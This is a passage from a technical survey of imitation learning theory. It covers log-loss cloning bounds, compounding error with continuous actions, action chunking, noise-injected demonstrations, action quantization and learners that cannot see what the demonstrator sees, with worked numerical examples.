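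$$H\sqrt{\frac{K}{nH}}=\sqrt{\frac{HK}{n}}.$$

Since $\sigma^2$ is at most $HK$, the loss matches the first term of the upper bound. Every learner incurs this loss with probability at least 1/8 on some version of the task. With 100 steps and 10,000 runs, the loss is about 0.1 points if the demonstrator chooses afresh at every step and about 1 point if it chooses once for the whole run. In the second case, the number of runs needed for a given gap grows with $H^2$, even though there are only two candidate policies. Asking the demonstrator questions doesn't help, because each answer is another random choice of the same kind.

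The lower bound does not conflict with the $1/n$ rate that Rajaraman and colleagues obtained for stochastic demonstrators in the tabular setting, because their rate is an average over draws of the data, while the lower bound applies to an individual clone. The lower bound also relies on a suboptimal demonstrator, since an optimal one would randomize only between lanes of equal value.

Long tasks are easier to imitate if no single action matters much. Let $\tilde\mu$ be the most that one action can lose or gain compared with the demonstrator's average. Then $\sigma^2\le\tilde\mu^2H$, and if $\tilde\mu$ stays constant as tasks get longer, the number of runs needed for a given gap grows only linearly with $H$. Foster and colleagues left open whether the same holds if $\tilde\mu$ is replaced by the recoverability $\mu$, which counts only losses.

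### Long answers from language models

A language model's error rate per token, $e$, depends on its training. The common worry that errors compound as an answer gets longer treats $e$ as fixed. If every token has an independent chance $e$ of being wrong, an answer of $H$ tokens is entirely right with probability $(1-e)^H$, which shrinks towards zero as $H$ grows. But suppose the teacher is deterministic and the model has a 0.0034 chance of disagreeing with it anywhere in a 1,000-token answer. The average error rate per token on the teacher's answers is then at most 0.0034, and it is 3.4 in a million if each answer with any disagreement contains exactly one.

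Foster and colleagues therefore expect that the error growth people observe comes from difficulties in learning the distribution of answers, caused for example by the network's design, the data or the optimisation, rather than from next-token training as such. When a correct final answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, their bound depends on the length of the answer only through $D_H^2$. That distance may grow with length if longer answers need a more complicated policy.

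For tasks of this form, where the state contains everything written so far, they also prove that the variance term has the right order for each teacher separately. For any teacher and reward, there is a second teacher so similar that $n$ answers can't reliably distinguish the two. If the reward may also have the opposite sign, then for large enough $n$, every learner has at least a one in four chance of losing order $\sqrt{\sigma^2/n}$ in one of the resulting cases.

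### Rare events

Closeness in Hellinger distance limits more than the loss of reward. Take any event that can happen during a run, such as a collision, and let $p$ be its probability under the clone and $q$ its probability under the demonstrator. In the inequality for changing distributions, let $f$ be 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. Then

$$|p-q|\le\sqrt{2(p+q)\,D_H^2}.$$

For events, the triangle inequality gives a slightly stronger result, $\sqrt p\le\sqrt q+D_H$. Squaring it and using $(x+y)^2\le2x^2+2y^2$ yields

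$$p\le2q+2D_H^2\big(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi_E}\big).$$

The clone can therefore at most double the probability of an event, apart from a term that shrinks as $1/n$. Foster and colleagues give this bound with $D_H^2$ where it should be $2D_H^2$. If the event has probability 0.004 under the clone and 0.001 under the demonstrator, and the policies otherwise behave alike, $D_H^2$ is about 0.001 and their version would limit the clone's probability to 0.003. The correction changes constants in their results for random demonstrators but not the rates.

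With a million policies, 10,000 runs and $\delta=0.05$, $D_H^2$ is at most 0.0034. If the demonstrator crashes once in 1,000 runs, the clone crashes in at most 0.9% of its runs. If the demonstrator never crashes, $\sqrt p\le D_H$ lowers that limit to 0.34%. The guarantee covers every event at once, including ones nobody thought of when training the policy. But guaranteeing a very low risk takes a lot of data. A limit of one crash in 10,000 runs requires about 336,000 recorded runs, even if the demonstrator never crashes.

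*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) had proved a bound of this kind for a learner that can ask for help. In that setting the world never resets, so a mistake made during learning can have permanent effects. The learner deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and, with the remaining probability, lets the demonstrator decide. This bounds the probability, under the learner, of events that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator always in control, even though the learner starts out knowing nothing. Its requests for help quickly become less frequent.

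The Hellinger distance is also the right quantity to control when the reward is unknown. For any two policies, Foster and colleagues construct a reward between 0 and $R$ under which the imitation gap is at least $R\,D_H^2/6$. This reward may have to depend on the whole run, not just single steps. A clone that is far from the demonstrator in this distance may still do well on a particular task, but no guarantee of a small gap can hold for all such rewards.

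### Experiments with longer and longer tasks

Foster and colleagues tested the predictions on four tasks whose length they could vary. In each task, the demonstrator was a neural network and the clone was a network of the same design that started from new random weights, so the policy class contained the demonstrator's policy. They scaled the rewards so that the demonstrator averaged at most 1 at every length, which keeps $R$ roughly constant.

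In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk to the right, and in Beamrider, an Atari game, the player shoots at enemies. In both, the demonstrator always took its mean or most probable action. The longest Walker2d runs had 500 steps. On Walker2d, the scaled gap for a given number of runs hardly changed with the horizon. This is consistent with the unscaled gap growing in proportion to $H$, as the bound for one point per step predicts, but not with quadratic growth over that range. On Beamrider, the gap became somewhat smaller as the game got longer. Foster and colleagues suggest that this is because longer runs contain more examples of a rule that stays the same. The theory allows this because its lower bound applies only to the worst tasks.

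The gap depended more on the horizon in the other two tasks. In Car, a vehicle moves forward one row at a time and changes lanes to avoid obstacles. It earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal without a collision. The gap in this task rose slightly with the horizon.

Dyck is a small language task in which the model must complete a sequence of round, square and curly brackets so that every bracket closes in the right order. Both demonstrator and clone were six-layer transformers, and a valid sequence earned a reward of 1. The gap clearly grew with $H$, although the transformer shares its weights across all positions. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the policy's complexity rather than to compounding error, because longer sequences can have more brackets open at once, and closing them correctly takes a more complex rule. As a rough measure of complexity, they used the logarithm of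 the product of the sizes of the demonstrator network's weight matrices. This measure increased strongly with $H$ on Dyck and only a little on Car, in line with the gaps. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from two tasks and an indirect measure, and does not exclude other causes.

The experiments are less informative about the choice of loss. Cloning with the squared error did about as well as with the log loss on Walker2d and Car. On Walker2d, this is because the policy adds Gaussian noise to a predicted action, which makes the two losses nearly the same. On Beamrider, the squared-error clone failed to learn even from 500 runs, which Foster and colleagues suspect was due to a problem with optimisation or tuning.

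Another experiment tracked a single training run on Walker2d to see which quantity best predicted the reward. With the log loss, both the validation loss and an estimate of the Hellinger distance followed the reward closely. With the squared error, some versions of the policy had almost the same validation loss but very different rewards, though the estimated Hellinger distance still distinguished them.

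### When interaction still helps

For policy classes that use the same rule at every step, interactive learning cannot improve on the log-loss bound in general. The proof uses an example with two states and two candidate policies. A run starts in the rare state with probability of order $1/n$ and stays in its starting state throughout. The candidates differ only in the rare state, where the right action earns a point at every step. If the rare state has probability $1/n$, there is a 37% chance that none of the $n$ runs starts there, and the learner then has to guess. Its average loss is about $0.18H/n$. Asking the demonstrator doesn't help, since the learner can't choose where it starts. Mistakes in this task are easy to recover from, because each wrong action loses only one point.

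Foster and colleagues also considered a measure that counts only the runs in which the learner queries the expert. Even by this measure, cloning is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible on some tasks.

With a separate rule for each step, interaction does help. A version of DAgger trained with the log loss has an imitation gap of order

$$\mu\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\log|\Pi_h|}{n},$$

up to logarithms of $H$, where $\Pi_h$ is the set of rules available at step $h$. For the 22-state table with 100 steps, 10,000 runs and $\mu=1$, this is 0.15 whether or not the steps share a rule. Cloning has a bound of 15 when they don't and 0.15 when they do.

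Foster and colleagues construct three further cases in which interaction helps for reasons that have little to do with the horizon. In the first, a run has two decisions. The demonstrator picks its first action at random from a secret half of the $N$ possible actions. Every action in that half leads to a state where any second action succeeds, while the rest lead to a state that the demonstrator never visits, where only one of two actions is right. An interactive learner can choose its first action at random and, if it reaches the second state, ask which action is right. Within five runs it has a 97% chance of learning this, after which it always succeeds. A clone has to learn which actions are in the secret half, which takes on the order of $N$ runs.

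The advantage, however, depends on a lower bound that applies only to learners whose final policy belongs to the class. Such a policy must choose evenly among some half of the first actions. Without this restriction, a learner could repeat the first action of a single recorded run and succeed every time. Foster and colleagues expected that a more complicated example would remove the restriction, but they had not proved it.

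The second case concerns what the learner can ask the demonstrator. The setting is similar, except that in the unvisited state the demonstrator chooses at random from a secret half of the actions. If the demonstrator reveals the value of each action there, the learner needs only one visit to find a good one. If it only demonstrates actions, even an interactive learner is slow to identify the secret half. Adding values to the original recordings doesn't help, because the recordings never reach that state. The same restriction on the final policy applies.

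The third case, in which deliberate exploration helps, adds a third state to the two-state example. The learner can reach this state from the common state by an action that neither candidate policy takes. The demonstrator's action there depends on which of the two policies it follows, so a learner that goes there on purpose and asks the demonstrator what to do can identify the right policy within a few runs. DAgger only tries actions that some candidate policy would take, so it never reaches the third state and does no better than cloning.

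Foster and colleagues measure the demonstrator's effort in runs, treating the answers on a whole run as one unit. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* counts individual states instead. Its method, STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the run, gets the right action there from the demonstrator and updates the policy at once. For a deterministic demonstrator in the class, the imitation gap after $N$ answers is of order $\mu H\log|\Pi|/N$.

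In the 22-state example with a point per step and one shared rule, 10,000 answers reduce STAGGER's bound to 0.15 when $\mu=1$. The same number of labels makes only 100 complete recordings, for which cloning's bound is 15. If an interactive answer costs $C$ times as much as a recorded action, STAGGER has the better bound as long as $C$ is well below $R/\mu$, which is 100 here. This comparison leaves out the cost of running the policy. STAGGER needs 10,000 runs to collect its 10,000 answers, and many of those runs use a policy that still makes mistakes.

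On four simulated robots with runs of 1,000 steps, STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels. The advantage was smaller on the easier tasks. A second method in the same work starts with ordinary recordings, discards every policy inconsistent with them, and only then queries the expert. This avoids using hard-to-get answers on situations the recordings already cover.

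## Why continuous actions bring compounding error back, 2022 to 2026

For a deterministic demonstrator, the log-loss guarantee depends on the probability that the clone chooses a different action at least once in a run. That probability can be small when actions are words or button presses, but a steering angle is a real number, so the clone's angle will almost certainly differ from the demonstrator's at every step. Turning the wheel by 12.301 degrees instead of 12.300 counts as a different action. The two runs then never coincide, so the total variation between their distributions is 1 and the squared Hellinger distance is 2, the largest possible values. Both are the same whether the angles differ by a thousandth of a degree or by ninety degrees. The resulting bound on the imitation gap exceeds $R$, so it guarantees nothing.

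*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers a learner given exact examples of a function on the interval from 0 to 1 with slope at most 1. With $n$ examples the average error can fall to order $1/n$, but in the worst case the learner's expected 0-1 loss stays at 1 however large $n$ is. The log-loss theorem remains true, but its bound depends on how many policies are needed to approximate every member of the class, and no finite number is enough for deterministic policies with real-valued actions.

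The natural replacement is the distance between the two actions. Suppose that $Q_h^{\hat\pi}(s,a)$ changes by at most $L$ when the action changes by one unit. The performance difference lemma, averaged over the demonstrator's states, then gives

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\le L\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_h^{\pi_E}}\big\|\hat\pi_h(s)-\pi_{E,h}(s)\big\|.$$

In 2023, Maran, Metelli and Restelli proved a discounted version of this bound in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, and showed that $L$ can be infinite even when the dynamics and the policy are well behaved. In their example, the state is a number between −1 and 1 that grows in magnitude by 15% at every step until it reaches an end of the interval, and the reward equals the state. With $\gamma=0.75$, the value function has a slope of at most 7.3. With $\gamma=0.9$, the growth outpaces the discounting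 and the slope at zero is infinite. They also proved a weaker guarantee for such cases, which depends on a power of the action error. Here the power is about 0.75, so an error of 0.0001 enters the bound as roughly 0.001.

### How an error grows or dies out

Whether $L$ is large depends on what happens to a small deviation after it enters the system. Let $x_t$ be a car's distance from the middle of its lane, and suppose that

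$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the steering action. If the driver fixes the actions in advance and never looks at the road, control theorists speak of open loop. Two cars that receive the same actions but start a small distance apart then see that distance multiplied by $a$ at every step. In closed loop the action depends on the state. With the rule $u_t=k\,x_t$, the distance is multiplied by $a+k$. A system is stable if the effect of a disturbance dies out, which in this example requires a factor between −1 and 1.

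| Factor per step | One error of 0.01, 20 steps later | A new error of 0.01 at each of 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.00000001 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.0012 | 0.088 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 1.2 | 0.38 | 1.87 |

Feedback can stabilise an unstable system or destabilise a stable one. When $a=0.9$, a demonstrator with $k=-0.4$ has a factor of 0.5, while a clone with $k=0.3$ has a factor of 1.2. In the middle of the lane, where $x$ is close to zero, both rules give almost the same action, so they are hard to tell apart from recordings of a careful driver.

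For systems with many dimensions, the usual definition is exponential incremental input-to-state stability. For any two starting states and any two sequences of actions, it requires

$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\|\le C\rho^{t}\|x_1-x'_1\|+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{t-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|,$$

with $C\ge1$ and $\rho$ below 1. The car with $a=0.9$ satisfies this with $C=1$ and $\rho=0.9$. Tu and colleagues brought such definitions into the theory of imitation in 2022, with a scale of degrees of stability, and Pfrommer and colleagues gave conditions the same year under which errors stay small. Their algorithms needed a great deal of extra information, such as an oracle for stability or the derivatives of the demonstrator's actions with respect to the state. Work on derivatives has continued. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) proves that training on derivatives of the actions tightens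 the bound on the policy's error. The bound on how far a run strays still multiplies that error by a factor that grows exponentially with time.

If the system is stable with the clone in control, compounding is limited. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the imitation gap is then at most $C(2+L_{\hat\pi})/(1-\rho)$ times the summed action error on the demonstrator's states, where $L_{\hat\pi}$ is the most that the clone's action can change per unit change in state. With $C=1$, $\rho=0.9$ and $L_{\hat\pi}=1$, the multiplier is 30 for a run of any length. However, a system that is stable with the demonstrator in control may not be stable with the clone in control.

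### Exponential growth in a stable system

Simchowitz and colleagues proved a lower bound based on this difficulty. Their learner receives $n$ runs of a demonstrator but does not know the dynamics. Both the demonstrator and the dynamics are smooth and deterministic. The system is stable both in open loop and with the demonstrator in control, so the effect of an isolated mistake would fade. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the imitation gap is the clone's extra expected cost.

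For any whole numbers $k\ge1$ and $s\ge2$, let $\varepsilon_n=n^{-s/k}$. There is a family of such tasks on which some learner achieves an action error of order $\varepsilon_n$ on the demonstrator's states, summed over the run. Yet for every learner that returns a "simple" policy, some task in the family has an imitation gap, averaged over draws of the data, of at least order

$$\min\Big\{1.05^{H}\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\Big\}.$$

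The constants $L$ and $M$ limit how fast the policy's average action and its slope can change. When $s=k$, the error $\varepsilon_n$ is $1/n$, and making the task 100 steps longer multiplies the number of demonstrations needed for the same guarantee by $1.05^{100}\approx132$. The demonstrator in these tasks never incurs a cost, so it is optimal and the bound also applies to the optimality gap.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings but need opposite corrections. For one choice of the paper's parameter, the state is $(x,y)$, the action is $(u,v)$, and the systems and their demonstrators are as follows.

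| | Next $x$ | Next $y$ | Demonstrator's $u$ | Demonstrator's $v$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System A | $1.5x+0.75y+u$ | $-0.75x+v$ | $-1.5x-0.75y$ | $0.75x$ |
| System B | $-0.875x+0.75y+u$ | $v$ | $0.875x-0.75y$ | $0$ |

Both systems settle without any control input, and each demonstrator brings its own system to rest in one step. In every recording that starts with $x=0$, both demonstrators choose $u=-0.75y$ and $v=0$, and $x$ stays at zero. These recordings therefore contain no information about how to respond when $x$ is not zero.

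A clone that copies the demonstrator on these recordings, and whose response is close to linear near the origin, must use a rule of the form $u=cx-0.75y$ for some number $c$. The influence of $y$ on $x$ kept system A stable in open loop, but the term $-0.75y$ cancels it. Each step then multiplies $x$ by $1.5+c$ in system A and by $c-0.875$ in system B. Even with the best compromise, $c=-0.3125$, these factors are 1.1875 and −1.1875, so a deviation in $x$ grows 31-fold in 20 steps in either system.

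The construction needs a source for the first deviation, because if everything were linear, a few exact recordings would reveal the demonstrator's rule on the states it visits. Half the runs therefore start in a separate region, where the demonstrator cancels out a nonlinear function that the learner can estimate only to within $\varepsilon_n$. The leftover error pushes $x$ away from zero. A learner could keep this deviation from growing by doing nothing near the origin, but it would then fail to copy the demonstrator on $y$, which leads to a loss of at least order $1/(ML^2)$.

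A simple policy is one whose average action is a smooth function of the current state alone and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. Examples are an ordinary network trained with squared error and the same network with Gaussian noise of fixed size. The result holds however the learner arrives at the policy. It also covers offline reinforcement learning, because all the tasks in the family share one cost function, which gives no information about the dynamics. A learner that knew the dynamics could restrict itself to policies that stabilise the system.

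If the system may be unstable in open loop, the bound becomes $\min\{2^H\varepsilon_n,1\}$ up to constants. It applies to every learner that has only the demonstrator's runs, including learners whose policies use memory or arbitrary randomness. For a run of 100 steps, the construction needs a state with at least 43 dimensions.

None of this contradicts Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound. Their $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the imitator's action differs at all from the expert's. For real-valued actions this probability is 1, so the bound becomes $H^2$, which is larger than any possible loss.

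### More complex policies and wider data

In stable systems, a policy that is not simple can sometimes escape. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional system that the learner knows except for one sign, $\xi$: $x_{t+1}=\xi\rho x_t+u_t$, where $\rho$ is a known number above 1 and $\xi$ is either 1 or −1. A smooth deterministic rule $u=kx$ gives a growth factor above 1 for at least one of the two signs. Several other policies work:

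- Alternate between $u=-\rho x$ and $u=\rho x$. One of the two is right, so $x$ is zero after two steps at most. With $\rho=1.2$ and a start at 0.01, the worst deviation on the way is 0.024.
- Watch what happens for one step, work out $\xi$, and cancel the deviation from then on.
- Toss a coin at every step to choose between the two rules. The chance that $x$ is still not zero halves each time, though in the rare unlucky runs it grows fast. With the same numbers, the expected deviation, counting anything above 1 as 1, never exceeds 0.026.
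- Use a deterministic rule that switches sign in ever narrower bands around zero. A deviation that falls in the wrong band grows into a band where the sign is right. This rule is not smooth.

These tricks matter because common robot policies do not meet the definition of a simple policy. A diffusion policy's randomness depends on the state, and a policy that commits to several actions at once does not act on the current state alone. In simulations of the hard stable system, a network trained with squared error strayed increasingly far from the demonstrator, and its deviation grew during training even as its validation loss fell. A diffusion policy did better, and carrying out four or eight predicted actions at a time did better still. Random actions beat all the learned policies in the long run, because the system damps any disturbance that the policy does not feed back into it. The system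 was designed to defeat ordinary cloning, so this ranking may not carry over to real robots.

Wider demonstrations also help ordinary cloning. In the two-system example, one recording with nonzero $x$ would be enough to tell whether the demonstrator plays $-1.5x$ or $0.875x$. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a bound for smooth deterministic clones with small enough prediction error, provided the demonstrator's states are spread smoothly over a region at every step after the first. The imitation gap is then at most order $H$ times the clone's summed prediction error, plus a term for the edges of the region. If the error per step is constant, the bound is quadratic in $H$ instead of exponential. The system has to be stable only when the demonstrator controls it. The spread matters because a smooth function that is accurate on average throughout a region cannot have a badly wrong slope there.

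### Committing to several actions at once

Nearly every large robot policy now executes actions in chunks, which are sequences of actions predicted together. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows why chunking can stop errors from growing exponentially in a system that is stable in open loop. While a chunk runs, the policy does not react to errors, so the system's own stability shrinks them.

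Suppose the car has $a=0.9$, the clone has $k=0.3$, and the clone plans as if the car followed $x_{t+1}=0.2x_t+u_t$, so that its feedback seems to halve the deviation at each step. For each chunk, the clone reads $x$ once, plans $\ell$ actions and carries them all out. On the real car, each chunk multiplies the deviation by $1.75\times0.9^\ell-0.75\times0.5^\ell$. The table starts from a deviation of 0.01.

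| Actions per chunk | Factor per chunk | Deviation after 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 0.079 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.0037 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.0021 |

The clone's model of the car is badly wrong throughout, but this no longer matters once chunks contain at least six actions. Zhang and colleagues prove this in general. Their result requires the policy to stabilise some imagined version of the dynamics, which need not resemble the real one, and the chunk to be longer than a threshold that grows only logarithmically with the stability and smoothness constants. The squared distance from the demonstrator's run, summed over all steps, is then at most a constant times the summed squared prediction error, and the constant does not depend on $H$. For rewards that vary smoothly, an average error of $e$ per step therefore gives an imitation gap of order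 $He$.

The robot has to execute the chunk, because a policy that predicts ten actions, executes one and then predicts again is still subject to the exponential lower bound. On Tool Hang, a precise assembly task in Robomimic, executing slightly longer chunks sharply raised the success rate, while training the network to predict further ahead had a limited effect. The robot in that task receives target positions for its hand, and a fast low-level controller tracks them, which makes the system roughly stable in open loop. On HalfCheetah, which has no such controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

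Chunks also work for reasons other than stability. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared chunks with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on what the camera showed several steps earlier. Their theory assumes that a small change in state or action changes the next state by at most the same amount, and that the policy's action changes by at most as much as the state. Let $d$ be the current deviation and $\varepsilon$ the prediction error. If the policy reacts at every step, the deviation can grow from $d$ to $d+(d+\varepsilon)$ in one step. It can therefore double each time, and the imitation gap can reach order $2^H\varepsilon$ over $H$ steps. In a chunk of $k$ actions, each action is off by at most $\varepsilon$ plus the deviation at the start of the chunk,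 so the deviation grows to at most $(k+1)d+k\varepsilon$ by the end. Over $H$ steps, the deviation can grow by a factor of about $(k+1)^{H/k}$. With $H=20$, that factor is 121 for chunks of ten, compared with about a million for single actions.

Delayed policies have the same upper bound, so the benefit comes from acting on an earlier, less disturbed state rather than from making fewer decisions. The table shows success rates in per cent for diffusion policies. The last column is for a policy that picks a random delay at each step.

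| Tasks | Single actions | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Libero, 90 tasks | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero, 10 long tasks | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

Some of the gain from predicting chunks instead of single actions has nothing to do with compounding. People pause during demonstrations, for instance when the robot's hand reaches a drawer handle, and a delayed or chunked policy can tell how long the pause has lasted, while a policy that sees only the current image cannot. On Robomimic, a fixed delay did worse than chunks, and Lazzati and colleagues attribute the difference to averaging. A network trained on chunks learns to predict each action from many earlier moments, and using these predictions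 in turn works like using several models. The random-delay policy does this without chunks and recovers most of the difference.

Direct measurements also make stability look like an incomplete explanation. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) disturbed one action at many states in twelve simulated manipulation tasks and replayed the remaining actions unchanged. Over 24 steps, the resulting deviation clearly shrank for at most 5.5% of the states and clearly grew for between 3% and 31%. For the rest, it changed by less than a factor of two or too erratically to classify. Over the first eight steps, it grew for between 40% and 85% of the states, because most of the growth happens early and then levels off. Stability allows some early growth through the constant $C$ but requires the deviation to decay afterwards, which Goyal rarely saw. Letting the policy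 choose a new action at every step seldom made the deviation shrink either.

### Adding noise while recording

Chunks are no use in an unstable system, where a deviation grows while the policy is not looking. Since no learner can avoid exponential growth there using the demonstrator's ordinary runs, the data have to change. Zhang and colleagues analyse a simple procedure:

1. Record half of the runs normally.
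2. In the other half, add random noise of size $\sigma$ to each action before the machine carries it out, so that it drifts off course.
3. Label every state with the action the demonstrator intended, without the noise.
4. Clone the combined recordings in the ordinary way.

Like Pomerleau's shifted images, the noisy runs show how to steer back, but the corrections are the demonstrator's own rather than calculated. Noise of equal strength in all directions is enough, because the noise enters the system through the actions, just as a clone's mistakes do. The noise therefore spreads the recordings most in the directions where mistakes grow fastest.

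When the dynamics and policies are smooth and the demonstrator keeps the system stable, the summed squared distance from the demonstrator's run is at most of order $H/\sigma^2$ times the summed squared prediction error on the combined data. If $\sigma$ is fixed and the error per step is $e$, the imitation gap is therefore at most of order $H^{3/2}e$. Under mild further conditions on how the errors are distributed, the extra dependence on $H$ disappears once the prediction error is small enough.

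Maran and colleagues showed in 2023 that adding noise to the demonstrator's actions gives stronger guarantees, but only relative to the noisy demonstrator, who may do worse than the original. Zhang and colleagues prove that a better analysis could not remove this limitation. With noisy runs alone, the average course differs slightly from the original demonstrator's, and on some tasks a squared error of order $\sigma^4$ remains however accurately the clone fits the data, where $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise. That would favour a very small $\sigma$. Mixing in runs without noise removes the bias and allows $\sigma$ to be as large as the smoothness of the system permits.

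On HalfCheetah, the procedure matched DAgger and DART, which adjusts its noise to the clone's mistakes, even though the procedure collected all its data in one go and never ran the clone. More noise helped, up to a limit. Recording the noisy actions as labels, however, ruined performance at the highest noise level. On a simulated humanoid, the simple procedure was more reliable than either interactive method. Adding noise may be less acceptable on a real machine, such as a robot hand doing delicate work or a car on a public road.

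The learner's own runs are the other source of such data. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) analyses policies that control the electric field in a plasma. Cloning errors can grow exponentially in this setting, but if the error on the learner's own runs is small, they grow only polynomially over a long period.

### Rounding the actions

Many robot models instead make the set of actions finite by dividing the range of each action component into equal bins and predicting bin numbers, as a language model predicts words. The log-loss theory then applies to predicting the bins, but the robot carries out a representative action for the bin instead of the demonstrator's exact action, and no amount of data removes that difference.

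*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* bounds what the rounding costs. Let $\varepsilon_q$ be the largest rounding error. For a demonstrator that acts at random in a stable system, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the imitation gap is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+H^2\varepsilon_q.$$

The policy class must contain the rounded demonstrator, and every policy in it must choose bins with nearly the same probabilities in neighbouring states. This condition prevents the error from growing exponentially. In a stable system, rounding shifts the state by order $\varepsilon_q$, so at each step the clone has a chance of that order of choosing a different bin than it would have on the demonstrator's path. Over $H$ steps the chance is of order $H\varepsilon_q$, and a wrong choice can lose up to $H$ points.

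A deterministic demonstrator cannot meet this condition, because its rounded action jumps at the edge of a bin. The paper therefore allows jumps of a few bin widths and obtains a gap of order $H\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n+H\varepsilon_q$ if the demonstrator's action changes slowly enough with the state. This requirement is severe, because on the car with $a=0.9$ the action must change by less than 0.1 per unit of state, and feedback that weak could not make the car unstable.

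Smaller bins lower the rounding error but give the learner more policies to choose between. Suppose an action lies between −1 and 1, there are $B$ bins, and the policy picks a bin in each of 22 situations. Then $\varepsilon_q=1/B$ and $\log|\Pi|=22\ln B$. The table evaluates the bound for deterministic demonstrators at 100 steps and 10,000 runs, with constants set to 1 and $\delta$ left out.

| Bins | From limited data | From rounding | Total |
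| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.51 | 10.00 | 10.51 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 2.01 |
| 455 | 1.35 | 0.22 | 1.57 |
| 10,000 | 2.03 | 0.01 | 2.04 |

Bins that are much too wide add far more error than bins that are much too narrow. The best number of bins here is $n/22$, which grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations, $n$. If the bins stay fixed, the loss from rounding remains even with unlimited demonstrations. No method can avoid this loss in the worst case. For learners that fit each step's policy without using data from later steps, the paper proves lower bounds on the imitation gap of order $H(1/n+\varepsilon_q)$ for deterministic demonstrators and $H(1/\sqrt n+\varepsilon_q)$ for random ones.

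The shape of the bins matters as well as their size. Some developers train a network to choose a small set of representative actions, which can make the average rounding error on the recordings very low. But such a scheme may map two almost identical actions to distant representatives, which equal bins cannot do. The paper constructs a stable task with a smooth demonstrator where a learned scheme's average error on the demonstrator's runs is of order $\varepsilon_q$, yet the rounded policy loses a constant fraction of the reward even with unlimited data.

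The smoothness condition is unnecessary if the clone never reacts to its own deviations. In the paper's alternative method, the learner also fits a model of the dynamics, simulates a whole run from the real starting state, and then executes the simulated actions without observing the states it actually reaches. In a stable system, this reduces the loss from rounding from $H^2\varepsilon_q$ to $H\varepsilon_q$, which matches the lower bound. The method requires an accurate model of the dynamics over the full run, so the paper suggests simulating only short stretches at a time, as a chunked policy does.

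## When the learner cannot represent the demonstrator, 2025 to 2026

Rounding actions to fixed bins leaves an error that more data cannot remove, because no policy in the class matches the demonstrator exactly. The same problem arises more often when a small language model lacks the capacity to reproduce a large one's answers, or when a car's camera misses something the driver sees. In both cases the policy class is misspecified, and the log-loss guarantee of Foster and colleagues no longer applies.

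### A demonstrator who sees more

Suppose that the demonstrator chooses its action from the state $s$ and a hidden variable $c$, while the learner sees only $s$. With unlimited recordings, a log-loss clone takes each action as often as the demonstrator does on average in that state:

$$\bar\pi_h(a\mid s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{E,h}(a\mid s,c)\,\big|\,s\big].$$

*Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) studies language models that learn from a teacher with extra context, and it gives the remaining error exactly. For any policy $\hat\pi$ that sees only $s$,

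$$\mathbb{E}_{c\mid s}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s,c)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)=I(a;c\mid s)+\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The mutual information $I(a;c\mid s)$ measures how much $c$ helps predict the action once $s$ is known. Training can bring the last term to zero but cannot change the mutual information.

If the demonstrator is deterministic, the mutual information also bounds the imitation gap. Let $I$ be its sum over the steps of a run, averaged over the demonstrator's states, and let $\rho$ again be the chance that clone and demonstrator disagree at least once. Then

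$$1-\rho=\mathbb{E}^{\pi_E}\Big[\prod_{h=1}^{H}\bar\pi_h(a_h\mid s_h)\Big]\ge\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}^{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\bar\pi_h(a_h\mid s_h)\Big]\Big)=e^{-I}.$$

The inequality holds because the exponential function is convex. The last step holds because a deterministic demonstrator's actions have no randomness once $c$ is known, so the clone's expected log loss is exactly $I$. Since the gap is at most $R\rho$, as before,

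$$J(\pi_E)-J(\bar\pi)\le R\rho\le R\,(1-e^{-I}).$$

Suppose a driver approaches a crossing in ten steps. With probability 0.1, a pedestrian whom the camera cannot see is waiting there, and the driver brakes at every step. Otherwise the driver keeps going. Each correct action earns a point. The clone brakes at each step with probability 0.1, so it is wrong 18% of the time and loses 1.8 points on average. The mutual information is 0.325 per step, so $I=3.25$ and the bound is 9.6.

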